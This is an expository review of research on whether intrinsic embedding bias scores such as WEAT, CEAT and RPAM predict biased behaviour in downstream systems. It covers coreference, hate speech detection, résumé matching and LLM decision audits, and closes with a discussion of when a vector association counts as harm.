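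If the theory behind the intrinsic score were right, bias in the vectors should move the detector's precision and recall in opposite directions. If the vectors link African American English with hateful words, the detector should flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers its precision there, and catch more of the hateful ones, which raises its recall. The F1 gap might hardly change, because F1 combines precision and recall. An engineer who checked only F1 could miss that the detector censors one group more than another.

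Katô and Miyao say that their results don't fit this pattern well because the correlations are so small. But with the matched lists and WEAT, all eight correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign. For race, the word2vec correlations are 0.24 for precision and −0.20 for recall. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because precision and recall come from the same detectors and usually move in opposite directions. Only one of the twelve hate speech correlations with matched lists was statistically significant (0.33, for gender and recall), and twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance nearly half the time. There may be a real effect, but it is far too small to predict how a particular detector will behave.

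The matched lists for hate speech also fitted their task much less well than those for WinoBias. The words that stood for white-sounding tweets included *easter*, *photos* and *weeks*, and the harmless words included *playlist*, *gemini* and *blue*. These words are typical of certain tweets in the data, but they do not clearly represent a group or an attitude. The team also trained the hate speech embeddings on only 42 million words of Twitter text, so the vectors are likely to be noisier than those from Wikipedia. Better lists or more text might produce higher correlations.

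Some applications use the vectors directly. A search program, for example, can rank items by their cosine with the query, with no further training that could weaken or replace an association. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.83 between intrinsic bias and search results in models that match images with text. These models differ from word embeddings, but the result fits the idea that the scores predict biased behaviour best when the application does little more than compare vectors.

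### When the score falls and the gap grows

The occupation classifiers from *Bias in Bios* show that removing bias from an embedding can make an application worse. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using several versions of the same GloVe vectors. They compared hard debiasing, which keeps the gender component only in words like *she* and *king*, with strong debiasing, which removes it from every word, so that *he* and *she* have the same vector. They also tried deleting gendered words from the biographies.

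After training each classifier, they tested how well another program could guess the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

| Version | Occupation accuracy | Average gap in recall | Accuracy at guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
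| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap between men and women by almost a third. To explain this, Prost and colleagues measured how far the words in each biography lean towards male or female on average. In the original vectors, the average was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, with so much overlap that it was a poor guide to gender. About 95% of the words are neutral, and their small, irregular leanings almost obscure the signal from *he* and *she*. Hard debiasing sets these leanings to zero, which makes the pronouns' signal clearer. The classifier can then learn more easily that a biography with *she* in it is more likely to be a nurse's.

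In both debiased versions, every neutral word is equally close to *he* and *she*, so an intrinsic test with those two words would find no association. Yet the gap in recall was 0.119 in one version and 0.069 in the other. The team reports a single figure for each version, without the variation between training runs, so small differences, such as that between 0.069 and 0.070, are not meaningful. The difference between the two kinds of debiasing is larger, and the results for guessing gender differ in the same direction.

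Hard debiasing worked better in the coreference system that Zhao and colleagues tested, where it cut the WinoBias gap by more than half. That system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, and making the vector for *nurse* gender-neutral weakens the stereotypical link. An occupation classifier can use the pronoun directly as a clue, which hard debiasing doesn't remove. So the same change to the vectors, with the same effect on an intrinsic score, can help one application and harm another.

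Even within coreference resolution, the lowest score doesn't always go with the smallest gap. In *Compressed models for co-reference resolution*, Ioannides, Jadhav and colleagues (2023) debiased GloVe vectors with a soft and a hard method. They reported WEAT as a plain difference of associations instead of an effect size. The table gives WEAT for the larger of their system's two sets of vectors, and accuracy on WinoBias type 1 sentences.

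| Vectors | WEAT | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 65.7% | 34.6% | 31.1 points |
| Soft debiasing | 0.21 | 49.2% | 35.9% | 13.3 points |
| Hard debiasing | 0.00 | 64.1% | 46.2% | 17.9 points |

The gap was smallest when WEAT was 0.21. The difference was more striking on type 2 sentences, where the gap was 11.8 points with the original vectors and 0.7 after soft debiasing. Hard debiasing brought WEAT down to zero but left the gap almost unchanged, at 11.3 points.

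The smaller gap after soft debiasing isn't clearly an improvement, though. Accuracy on anti-stereotypical type 1 sentences rose by only 1.3 points, while accuracy on pro-stereotypical ones fell by 16.5. The gap shrank mainly because the system got more of the pro-stereotypical sentences wrong. Hard debiasing left a larger gap but raised accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences by 11.6 points, which many users would prefer. Three embeddings are too few to establish a trend, but they show why the gap should be reported with the two accuracies used to calculate it.

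### Embeddings from different sources

There is much less evidence about unaltered embeddings. Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, compared four embeddings that other researchers had trained separately: word2vec vectors from Google News, fastText vectors from medical articles, and two versions of BERT, one trained on hospital notes. They measured direct bias for words related to depression and recorded which gender the words leaned towards. They then trained classifiers to recognise depression in hospital notes.

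Their most informative experiment removed all gendered pronouns from the training notes, so the classifier could not learn a link between gender and depression from those notes. Each test note came in two versions, one with *he* and one with *she*. Any difference in how the classifier treated the two versions had to come from the vectors.

| Embedding | Direct bias | Depression words lean towards | Classifier misses fewer cases among | Ratio of miss rates |
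|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News word2vec | 0.04 | Women | Women | 0.36 |
| Medical fastText | 0.09 | Men | Men | 0.72 |
| Standard BERT | 0.02 | Women | Women | 0.76 |
| Hospital BERT | 0.04 | Men | Men | 0.62 |

The ratio divides the lower miss rate by the higher one, so 1 means equal treatment. With the Google News vectors, the classifier missed depression in the female versions of the notes 36% as often as in the male versions. These figures are for a support vector machine. A random forest classifier showed differences in the same direction for three of the embeddings and no difference for standard BERT.

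In each case in the table, the vectors and the classifier were biased in the same direction, but a larger bias in the vectors did not always mean a larger bias in the classifier. The medical fastText vectors had more than twice the direct bias of the Google News vectors but a much smaller effect on the classifier. Sogancioglu and Kaya found no strong correlation between the sizes of the two biases. However, with only four embeddings, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so the experiment couldn't have detected a moderate one. All four directions could also have matched by chance, with a probability of one in 16.

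The design also made bias in the vectors unusually easy to detect. When Sogancioglu and Kaya trained the support vector machine on the original notes, including pronouns, the hospital BERT classifier missed fewer cases among women, the opposite of what one would expect from its vectors. When the training data contain information about gender, the classifier can learn from that too, so the vectors are only one of several influences on its predictions.

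To test properly whether the scores can rank embeddings, a researcher would need to train the same application several times on each of many embeddings that differ in their text and algorithm. About 30 embeddings would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Enough public ones probably exist, but the studies described here did not use them this way.

In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested hard and soft debiasing and reported that bias in the embedding carries over into hate speech detectors. They examined separately whether a detector censors marginalised authors and whether it catches hate speech aimed at marginalised groups. A single measure of the gap between groups can mix up these two problems, and a change to the vectors that reduces one might not reduce the other.

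In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested six public embeddings with WEAT and the direct bias metric, because firms still use static embeddings as a cheaper alternative to large language models. They suggest using several metrics and assessing bias separately for each use, but leave the effects on consumers to future research. A bank could use their results to decide which associations to look out for in a customer-service program, but not to predict whether the program will treat customers unequally.

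For coreference resolution, testing the application directly takes little work. Katô and Miyao trained each system in about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor, and WinoBias is already available. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that searching for a combination of word lists, algorithm and task in which WEAT is predictive may take as much work as testing the application. Confirming such a combination also requires the application's bias scores. An intrinsic test saves the most work where there is no labelled test data, but without such data nobody can check whether its score predicts the application's behaviour.

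## Do the tests work on today's language and embedding models?

Researchers can run versions of WEAT on newer models, but the scores depend on the method of extracting each word's vector and rarely predict how a language model treats people. The tests are more informative for embedding models that rank search results or match applicants to jobs, because those models directly use the similarities that WEAT measures.

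### Words without a fixed vector

Contextual models such as BERT don't assign each word a fixed vector, so a tester using WEAT has to supply sentences and choose which of the model's vectors to compare.

In 2019, Chandler May and others proposed the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT. It inserts each test word into short templates, such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is here", chosen because they add little meaning. For BERT, it then takes the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, which can represent the whole sentence. The rest of the test is the same as WEAT, with sentence vectors in place of word vectors.

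In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested whether such templates are really neutral. They drew 20 random sets of occupations and scored each set for gender bias with nine templates. Neutral templates should agree on which sets are the most biased, but the correlations between these nine were often weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates consist of the same words.

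The team also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind RNSB, to compare the gendered words that the model predicts for each template's blank with those it predicts for "This is the ___". The divergence was 0.05 for "That is the ___" and 1.49 for "The ___ is an engineer", which is clearly not neutral. But "The ___ is a ___", which earlier researchers had used as a neutral template, had a divergence of 0.83, higher than the 0.72 for "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills".

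Scores agreed better across templates when Delobelle and colleagues used the vector of the inserted word instead of the marker's vector. The template still has an effect, because BERT computes every vector from the whole sentence.

The Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan published in 2021, uses real sentences instead of templates. It collects many sentences containing each test word, originally from Reddit comments, then picks one at random for every word and calculates d from the resulting vectors. It repeats this thousands of times and combines the results as a medical researcher would combine separate trials:

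combined d = (sum of v_i × d_i) / (sum of v_i), with v_i = 1 / (V_i + τ²)

Here d_i is the effect size from draw i, V_i is the estimated error in that effect size, and τ² is the variance between draws. More precise draws get more weight. The result no longer depends on a few templates, but it does depend on where the sentences come from. A single combined figure can also hide a lot of variation. If half the draws gave 1.0 and half gave −0.6, with equal weights, the combined d would be only 0.2, even though the model had strong associations in opposite directions in different contexts.

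### The comparisons of 2022

The first large comparison of these scores with behaviour found much the same as the work on static embeddings. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to detect toxic and hateful text, and had those that could generate text complete sentences about different groups. For each score they calculated the variance between groups, so a model that treated all groups alike would score zero. The 12 correlations between CEAT and behaviour ranged from −0.42 to 0.67.

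One problem was that CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the applications concerned toxicity. Cao and colleagues therefore chose 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from one application's data and ran CEAT again. Of the nine correlations with toxicity measures, eight rose and one stayed the same, and the average rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Katô and Miyao later found a similar benefit from matched word lists in static embeddings, though only for coreference resolution.

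The most striking increase was for gender, where the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The 0.91 figure comes from only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text. It is also the highest of nine results, so it is probably partly luck. For race, the correlation with the same measure stayed at 0.41.

The behavioural scores depended partly on how the text was generated. GPT-2 has a temperature setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. When the team raised this from 0.5 to 1.0 without changing the model, the share of its sentences that a classifier labelled negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A low correlation can therefore be due to noise in the measure of behaviour as well as to a poor intrinsic score.

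Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. Some intrinsic scores correlated strongly with the gap between men and women in the models' results, and others barely correlated with it, but with only five models a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. They recommend testing the application instead of using scores based on embeddings.

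Two other teams studied what happens inside a model when someone tries to remove a bias. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports that Ryan Steed and others found that lowering intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. Hadas Orgad, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and Yonatan Belinkov trained a classifier to recover gender from a model's internal vectors and measured how easily it could do so. This intrinsic score tracked the application's bias more closely than CEAT did. A classifier can use any gender information in the vectors, whereas CEAT registers only associations between the words on its lists.

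### Word probabilities in place of vectors

Testers often can't get the vectors of the largest models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes this as a growing obstacle to tests like WEAT. Many newer tests use a model's word probabilities or its answers instead.

One of these is the Relative Probability Association Metric, which Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, designed for models that generate text. To test *nurse*, the program gives the model the words *These words are associated: "nurse" and*, followed by an opening quotation mark. It then reads off the model's score z for each attribute word as the next word, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

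p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / (sum of exp(z(u, t)) over all attribute words u)

Here t is the target word and v is one of the attribute words. Suppose that for the target word *nurse*, the attribute words *he*, *man*, *she* and *woman* get shares of 0.15, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30 (invented figures). The male words average 0.125 and the female words 0.375, so the association of *nurse* is −0.25. The formula for d is the same as in WEAT. Because of the division, the total probability that the model gave to the listed words doesn't affect the result.

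Hodel and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a chat version of Mistral-7B, and found the expected association in all ten WEATs in each model. They then compared RPAM with the models' output. The chat model rated the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with its RPAM scores. Mistral-7B and a fine-tuned GPT-2 classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Labels from RPAM matched theirs with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.92, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

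These correlations are much higher than most earlier figures for language models, but they are not evidence about social bias. Hodel and colleagues acknowledge that the words and film reviews mostly have nothing to do with social groups. They chose this material because published human ratings allow a word-by-word comparison. A correlation across words also doesn't show how well a test compares models. RPAM could rank 399 words correctly within one model and still fail to identify which of two models will treat women worse.

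The human ratings, which psychologists published in 1986, had a correlation of 0.89 with the chat model's ratings, well above RPAM's 0.73. Researchers could therefore have predicted the model's answers better from those ratings than from RPAM, without running the model. RPAM clearly detects associations with pleasantness that the model shares with people. To show that it can also detect a particular model's bias, researchers would have to test it where models differ from people or from each other.

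Testers can also ask a model for its associations directly. In one such test, the model assigns each word in a list, such as *home* or *career*, to Julia or Ben. Xuechunzi Bai and others designed the test and, according to Abramski and colleagues, found that it predicted biased behaviour better than scores from vectors did. The test also works on models whose vectors are secret, because the tester needs only the model's answers.

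### Strong associations, small effects on decisions

The newest study of this kind, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), found no such link. It tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. Given a person's surname, each model divided 100 points between more and less prestigious universities, and between types of school. A model's association score was how many more points it gave the high-status options for ten elite surnames than for ten common ones. Ten rare surnames served as a control, since elite surnames are often unusual.

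The models then scored 192 invented applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application had two versions that differed only in the surname, one elite and one common. The table shows how much an elite surname changed the score, in standard deviations.

| Model | Extra status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
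| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini had the strongest association and no measurable effect on decisions. Llama had one of the weakest associations and the only statistically significant effect, though it was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Abdullah X calculated this from the raw decision scores, which were on very different scales for different models. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is −0.19.

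With only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant, so a moderate relationship can't be ruled out. The association scores also had little to predict, because in five of the models the effect was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Still, an auditor who had seen only those scores would have wrongly expected the most bias from Gemini and Claude.

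The study tests whether associations carry over into decisions, which any intrinsic test assumes. It doesn't test WEAT itself, because its association scores come from prompts. Every application contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and models may rely more on a surname when they have less evidence, as the coreference systems did with the stereotypes in WinoBias. Removing the explicit scoring weights from the instructions did not produce a reliable advantage for elite surnames either.

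### Removing an association before training

Another way to test the link is to change the association and see whether the decisions change. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, using versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with two to eight billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and used the gap between the two answers' probabilities as the intrinsic score. They then trained each model to give the two answers nearly equal probabilities. The average gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi.

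The team next fine-tuned the original and altered models to predict employment, income and credit risk from short descriptions of people. Across three models, three data sets and three measures of the gap between men and women, the gap was smaller with the altered model in 23 of 27 comparisons. When the team instead kept the language models fixed and trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors, the gap shrank in 24 of 27. These results support the claim that intrinsic bias contributes to biased decisions better than a correlation would, because the team changed the association before training the classifiers.

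Most of the improvements were small, however. For Llama on the income data, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 fell only from 0.308 to 0.303, although the intrinsic gap had fallen by about 90%. On the employment and income data, this difference did not shrink by more than 0.011 in any fine-tuned model. The changes were larger on the credit data, the smallest set, but the difference fell from 0.138 to 0.070 in Phi and rose from 0.050 to 0.118 in Llama.

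The income data help explain this. Each description states the person's sex, and the correct answers record who earned more, so fine-tuning can teach a model the income gap between men and women regardless of what it associated with women before. The result is consistent with Steed and others' finding that debiasing before fine-tuning does little. It also shows that how far the intrinsic score falls is a poor predictor of how much decisions improve.

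### Behavioural tests also disagree

An intrinsic score can predict biased behaviour only if that behaviour is consistent. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten behavioural tests on ten large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests included WinoBias, choosing between job candidates, and writing reference letters. Eight of the tests detected gender bias. The other two used direct questions about stereotypes, which most models nearly always answered neutrally.

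But the eight tests did not rank the models consistently from least to most biased. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their agreement was 0.07, slightly below the average of 0.12 expected by chance. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women, while generated text and coreference resolution still followed the usual male stereotypes. A WEAT that correctly found a link between men and careers would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of bias in the hiring choices.

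Part of the disagreement is noise. Guey and colleagues split each test's items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. The estimated reliability was 0.57 for WinoBias, 0.56 for the hiring test and 0.11 for a test that asks models to agree or disagree with statements. Noise in two measures reduces the correlation between them by a known factor:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

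Even an intrinsic score that measured the underlying bias perfectly would therefore be expected to correlate at only √0.57, or 0.75, with these WinoBias results, and at 0.33 with the test that uses statements. The reliability estimates are very uncertain because each test had at most 40 items.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the tests rank models differently. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which differed more from the rest, several tests became more reliable but their rankings still did not agree. They conclude that the tests most likely measure different things. If so, no single intrinsic score could predict the results of all the tests, and a researcher has to choose one behaviour before asking whether a score predicts it.

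### When the similarity is the output

Search and matching programs avoid much of this problem. An embedding model turns a whole text, such as a job advert or a résumé, into one vector. A simple matching program then ranks résumés by the cosine between their vectors and the advert's, with no trained classifier in between.

Suppose q is the vector of the advert, and a tester makes two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, John or Mary. The difference in treatment is

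cos(q, résumé with John) − cos(q, résumé with Mary)

This measurement of the vectors is also exactly what the program acts on, so a test of this kind is both intrinsic and extrinsic. Averaged over many pairs of résumés, the measurement equals WEAT's association s(q, A, B), with the advert as the target and the two sets of résumés as the attributes. A WEAT on single words such as *engineer* and *he* is only intrinsic, because the program never compares those two words.

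The tester still has to convert the difference into places in the ranking. For example, the cosines between 1,000 résumés and the advert might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a woman's name lowers the cosine by 0.01, an applicant who would have come 10th comes about 17th, and one who would have come 500th comes about 579th. If the employer interviews the top ten, the first applicant loses an interview, while the second wouldn't have had one anyway. WEAT's effect size d can't show this because it ignores the absolute size of the differences.

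In models that match images with text, tests on the embeddings also agree closely with tests on a task when the task uses the embeddings directly. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* used 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and measured whether each image was closer to 25 pleasant or 25 unpleasant words. The model then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to each image from about 20,000 short ones, each containing a word that people had rated for pleasantness. For images with more negative scores, the model retrieved sentences with more negative words.

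Across four experiments on bias, the average correlation between the two measures was between 0.78 and 0.91, partly because both are calculated from cosines between the same images and similar words. The correlation was weaker in some cases, falling to 0.51 and 0.53 when the model BLIP-2 searched for images using phrases that described Asian or Black men. So even for a search program, a score from 50 words or images is based on only a sample of the comparisons the program will make.

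### Audits of models for recruitment

Recruitment is an obvious use for such a test. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which Wilson and Caliskan had embedding models retrieve résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men the most. The audit measured the same similarity that a matching program would use.

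Two audits from the autumn of 2026 tested embedding models in less direct ways. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared six general-purpose embedding models of a type that job-matching services use. The main test used 99,000 biographies from *Bias in Bios* to calculate the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions. A lower average counted as more bias. The standard version of the E5 model scored 0.776. A version fine-tuned by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output, scored 0.599. Yadav concluded that distillation increases bias.

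The statistics in this audit are more careful than most. An early version treated all the pairs of biographies in a profession, up to 290 million, as independent, which made a difference of 0.0046 between two models appear overwhelmingly significant. But each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so Yadav compared the 28 professions' averages instead. The drop after distillation was still highly significant (p < 0.00000001).

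The trouble is with what the score measures. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between two groups equals the dot product of the groups' average vectors. If μ is the midpoint between those two averages and δ is the difference between them, then

average cosine = ‖μ‖² − ‖δ‖²/4

The score therefore falls if men's and women's biographies move apart, which makes δ longer. It also falls if all biographies become less alike, regardless of gender, which makes μ shorter. For gender alone to explain a drop of 0.177, δ would have to be at least 0.84 long. Two individual biographies with a cosine of 0.60 are only 0.89 apart, so the average man and the average woman in the same profession would have to be almost as far apart as two typical people. Most of the drop almost certainly comes from biographies becoming less alike in general. Yadav's own check also suggests this, because the effect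 of distillation was unstable and sometimes reversed when the audit centred the vectors at zero.

A second test is less sensitive to this problem. It checks whether a sentence is closer to a stereotypical ending than to an anti-stereotypical one. For stereotypes about professions, E5 placed the stereotypical ending closer by 0.0129 after distillation (p = 0.0004), compared with 0.0018 before. The 0.0129 gap would remain statistically significant after correcting for the 24 comparisons in that test, but it is very small. Yadav did not test whether any of this changes a ranking of candidates, and lists that as future work.

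Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran WEAT on job adverts. They wrote 20 adverts with words such as *competitive* and *decisive*, which earlier research links with male-dominated jobs, and 20 with words such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. In two embedding models, the first set was closer to male words such as *he* and *son*, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

Separately, six small chat models played the part of a recruiter and rated how well each job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the supportive ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, which was not a significant difference. These ratings are consistent with the WEAT scores, but the embedding models that gave those scores did not produce any of the ratings, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the scores as indirect evidence.

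The WEAT and chat model results also agreed less well for separate parts of the adverts. WEAT gave large effect sizes for the job titles alone, 1.42 and 1.45, and a smaller one, 1.01, for the full descriptions in one of the embedding models. With the chat models, by contrast, women's ratings still differed by 0.69 points between the two kinds of advert when only the description was shown, but there was no significant difference when only the title was shown. An employer who used the WEAT scores to decide which part of an advert to rewrite might have started with the title, which made no detectable difference to the recommendations.

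## When is an association in the vectors a harm?

An employer may learn from a WEAT that a job advert is closer to male words than to female ones. The test doesn't measure whether that closeness harms anyone, so the employer still has to decide. Some researchers regard the association as a harm in itself, while others see it as a possible cause of harm or just a fact about the text.

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers in this field and found that researchers often gave vague or inconsistent reasons for studying bias, without arguing why the bias was wrong. Their methods also fitted those reasons poorly. For example, a paper might begin with applicants who are denied job interviews, then report cosines between first names and words like *rainbow*. Researchers also tended to ignore relevant work from other fields, although Blodgett and colleagues say WEAT has a basis in psychology.

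Their demand that authors say who is harmed, how and why is hard to meet with a WEAT score alone. For example, the test of male and female names with career and family words gave a d of 1.81. If the worry is that a recruitment program will rank women lower for management jobs, somebody should test the rankings. If it is that a writing assistant will complete sentences about women with weddings and sentences about men with salaries, somebody should look at the sentences and how readers react to them. The score might also be meant only to describe how people write. It is compatible with all three possibilities, but it isn't direct evidence of either harm.

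### What the score is supposed to measure

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and construct validity is the extent to which a stand-in, such as an IQ test, measures it. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to language models, treating bias as the construct and a score such as WEAT as the stand-in.

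*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives examples of how measurements can go wrong. COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes mistaken arrests. Errors can also differ between groups. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more, so averaging many profiles wouldn't remove the error. WEAT has a similar problem with ethnicity, because a minority's names are usually rarer.

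Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into several components. The table applies six of them to WEAT and similar scores, following the definitions in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) and *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*.

| Component | What it asks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Flowers come out as more pleasant than insects |
| Content validity | Does the score cover every relevant part of the construct? | No. It compares a few word lists and ignores groups that aren't on them |
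| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | For gender, vectors in 25 languages agree with speakers' implicit associations. For race, regional scores stop agreeing after a control for name frequency |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Not reliably. Word frequency and grammatical gender also change it |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Only in restricted settings. For coreference resolution, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. Katô and Miyao found strong correlations, but only with word lists matched to the task. Neither team found a reliable link for hate speech detection |
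| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? | Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every IAT result they tested |

WEAT has another weakness as a measure of implicit bias, the kind the IAT was designed to detect. A newspaper may print columns arguing that women belong at home, and its news stories may mention women's children more often than men's. The columns state a prejudice openly, while the stories may reflect a habit the reporters never noticed. Both change the same cosines, so *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that a WEAT score mixes explicit and implicit bias and measures neither properly.

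Van der Wal and colleagues point out that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the score itself. WEAT can be a fair measure of how English text associates gender with careers and a poor measure of ethnic prejudice. Neither interpretation is about harm, so a researcher needs a further argument to call the score a measure of harm, and the two sides disagree about what that argument should be.

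### The case that the association is already a harm

Representational harm concerns how a group is portrayed, and an embedding contains a portrayal. No fact about people with African American names could make the closeness of those names to words like *filth* and *murder* accurate. An insulting dictionary definition of an ethnic group would be objectionable even before anyone looked it up, and one could say the same of a published table of vectors.

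The table is also made for reuse, so an engineer who downloads it for a search tool or a film-review program gets the association too and has little reason to check for it. If ten products use the same vectors, correcting the vectors once may be easier than finding the problem in each product. The association can also last a long time. Caliskan and colleagues note in a 2016 draft of their paper that developers often switch off a program's learning once it is in use, so a flawed procedure may continue for years unexamined. Children also absorb prejudices from language, but parents and teachers can correct them.

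Arvind Narayanan, one of the inventors of WEAT, warned in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Learns Gender and Racial Biases From Language* that programs which copy human biases also reflect them back at people, which could create a feedback loop. For instance, people might publish a program's stereotyped sentences online, and the next embedding might then be trained on those sentences.

This argument is strongest for associations between ethnic names and pleasantness. It is weaker for occupations, where part of the association matches employment figures. It also relies heavily on what later users may do with the vectors, which makes it an argument about risk. Many people would accept that a demeaning association is a good reason to fix or label an embedding without accepting that anyone has yet been harmed.

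### The case that harm requires a use

Almost nobody reads a table of word vectors as they would a dictionary, so an association between two vectors does not by itself make anyone lose a job or feel insulted. Van der Wal and colleagues argue that harm can be defined only through a system's behaviour towards its users and society. Users may even need a system to distinguish between groups. For example, a program that detects heart conditions has to take a patient's sex into account.

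The experiments on applications partly support this view. Training on task data can override an association from the vectors, and changing the vectors often has little effect on how the finished system treats people. If an association doesn't affect how anyone is treated, it is hard to say whom it harms.

An association may also record something true, such as the fact that most nurses are women. It can still do harm, because a true statement about a group can lead to a wrong decision about one of its members. The occupation classifiers trained on biographies, for example, were less likely to recognise female surgeons partly because most surgeons are men.

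Van der Wal and colleagues still want researchers to measure bias inside models. If a translation program stereotypes professions, its developers need to know which part is responsible. An internal measurement can also suggest how a model might behave in a new product before anyone has tested it. On this view, WEAT is useful for identifying possible problems, which somebody then has to check by testing the product.

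Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, think the harm starts when a system produces an output. They borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effects of saying it. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one of its effects may be that somebody passes the salt. Similarly, producing a stereotyping sentence is something a system does, and the harm is an effect of it. Corvi and colleagues think a representational harm occurs when that effect includes strengthening a harmful social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as the sentence exists. Changes in people's beliefs or feelings can follow later.

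If that is right, the vectors alone do no representational harm, but a system can, even before anyone has measured an effect on a reader. An experiment can't easily detect whether a single sentence strengthens a hierarchy, so this part of the theory is close to a definition. It also deals with individual outputs from systems that generate language, whereas WEAT averages over lists of words.

Jacobs and Wallach observe that arguments about how to measure fairness are often really arguments about values, and this one is too, at least partly. Even if both sides knew what every application did with an embedding, they could still disagree about whether a demeaning portrayal is wrong when nobody sees it. A more useful test may be whether a product needs the association. Few products need one between African American names and *murder*, so for most, leaving it in carries a risk with no benefit.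 The association between *nurse* and *she* is harder to judge, because a program can use it to work out who a pronoun refers to, but will make mistakes when some of the nurses are men.

### Bias and prejudice

Caliskan and colleagues drew this kind of distinction, between bias and prejudice, when they introduced WEAT. In machine learning, "bias" can mean prior information, which any program needs to act intelligently. Knowing that flowers are pleasant is a bias in this sense, and so is knowing that most people called Amy are women. In the 2016 draft, they reserve "prejudice" for unacceptable biases, which are recognisable only by their consequences.

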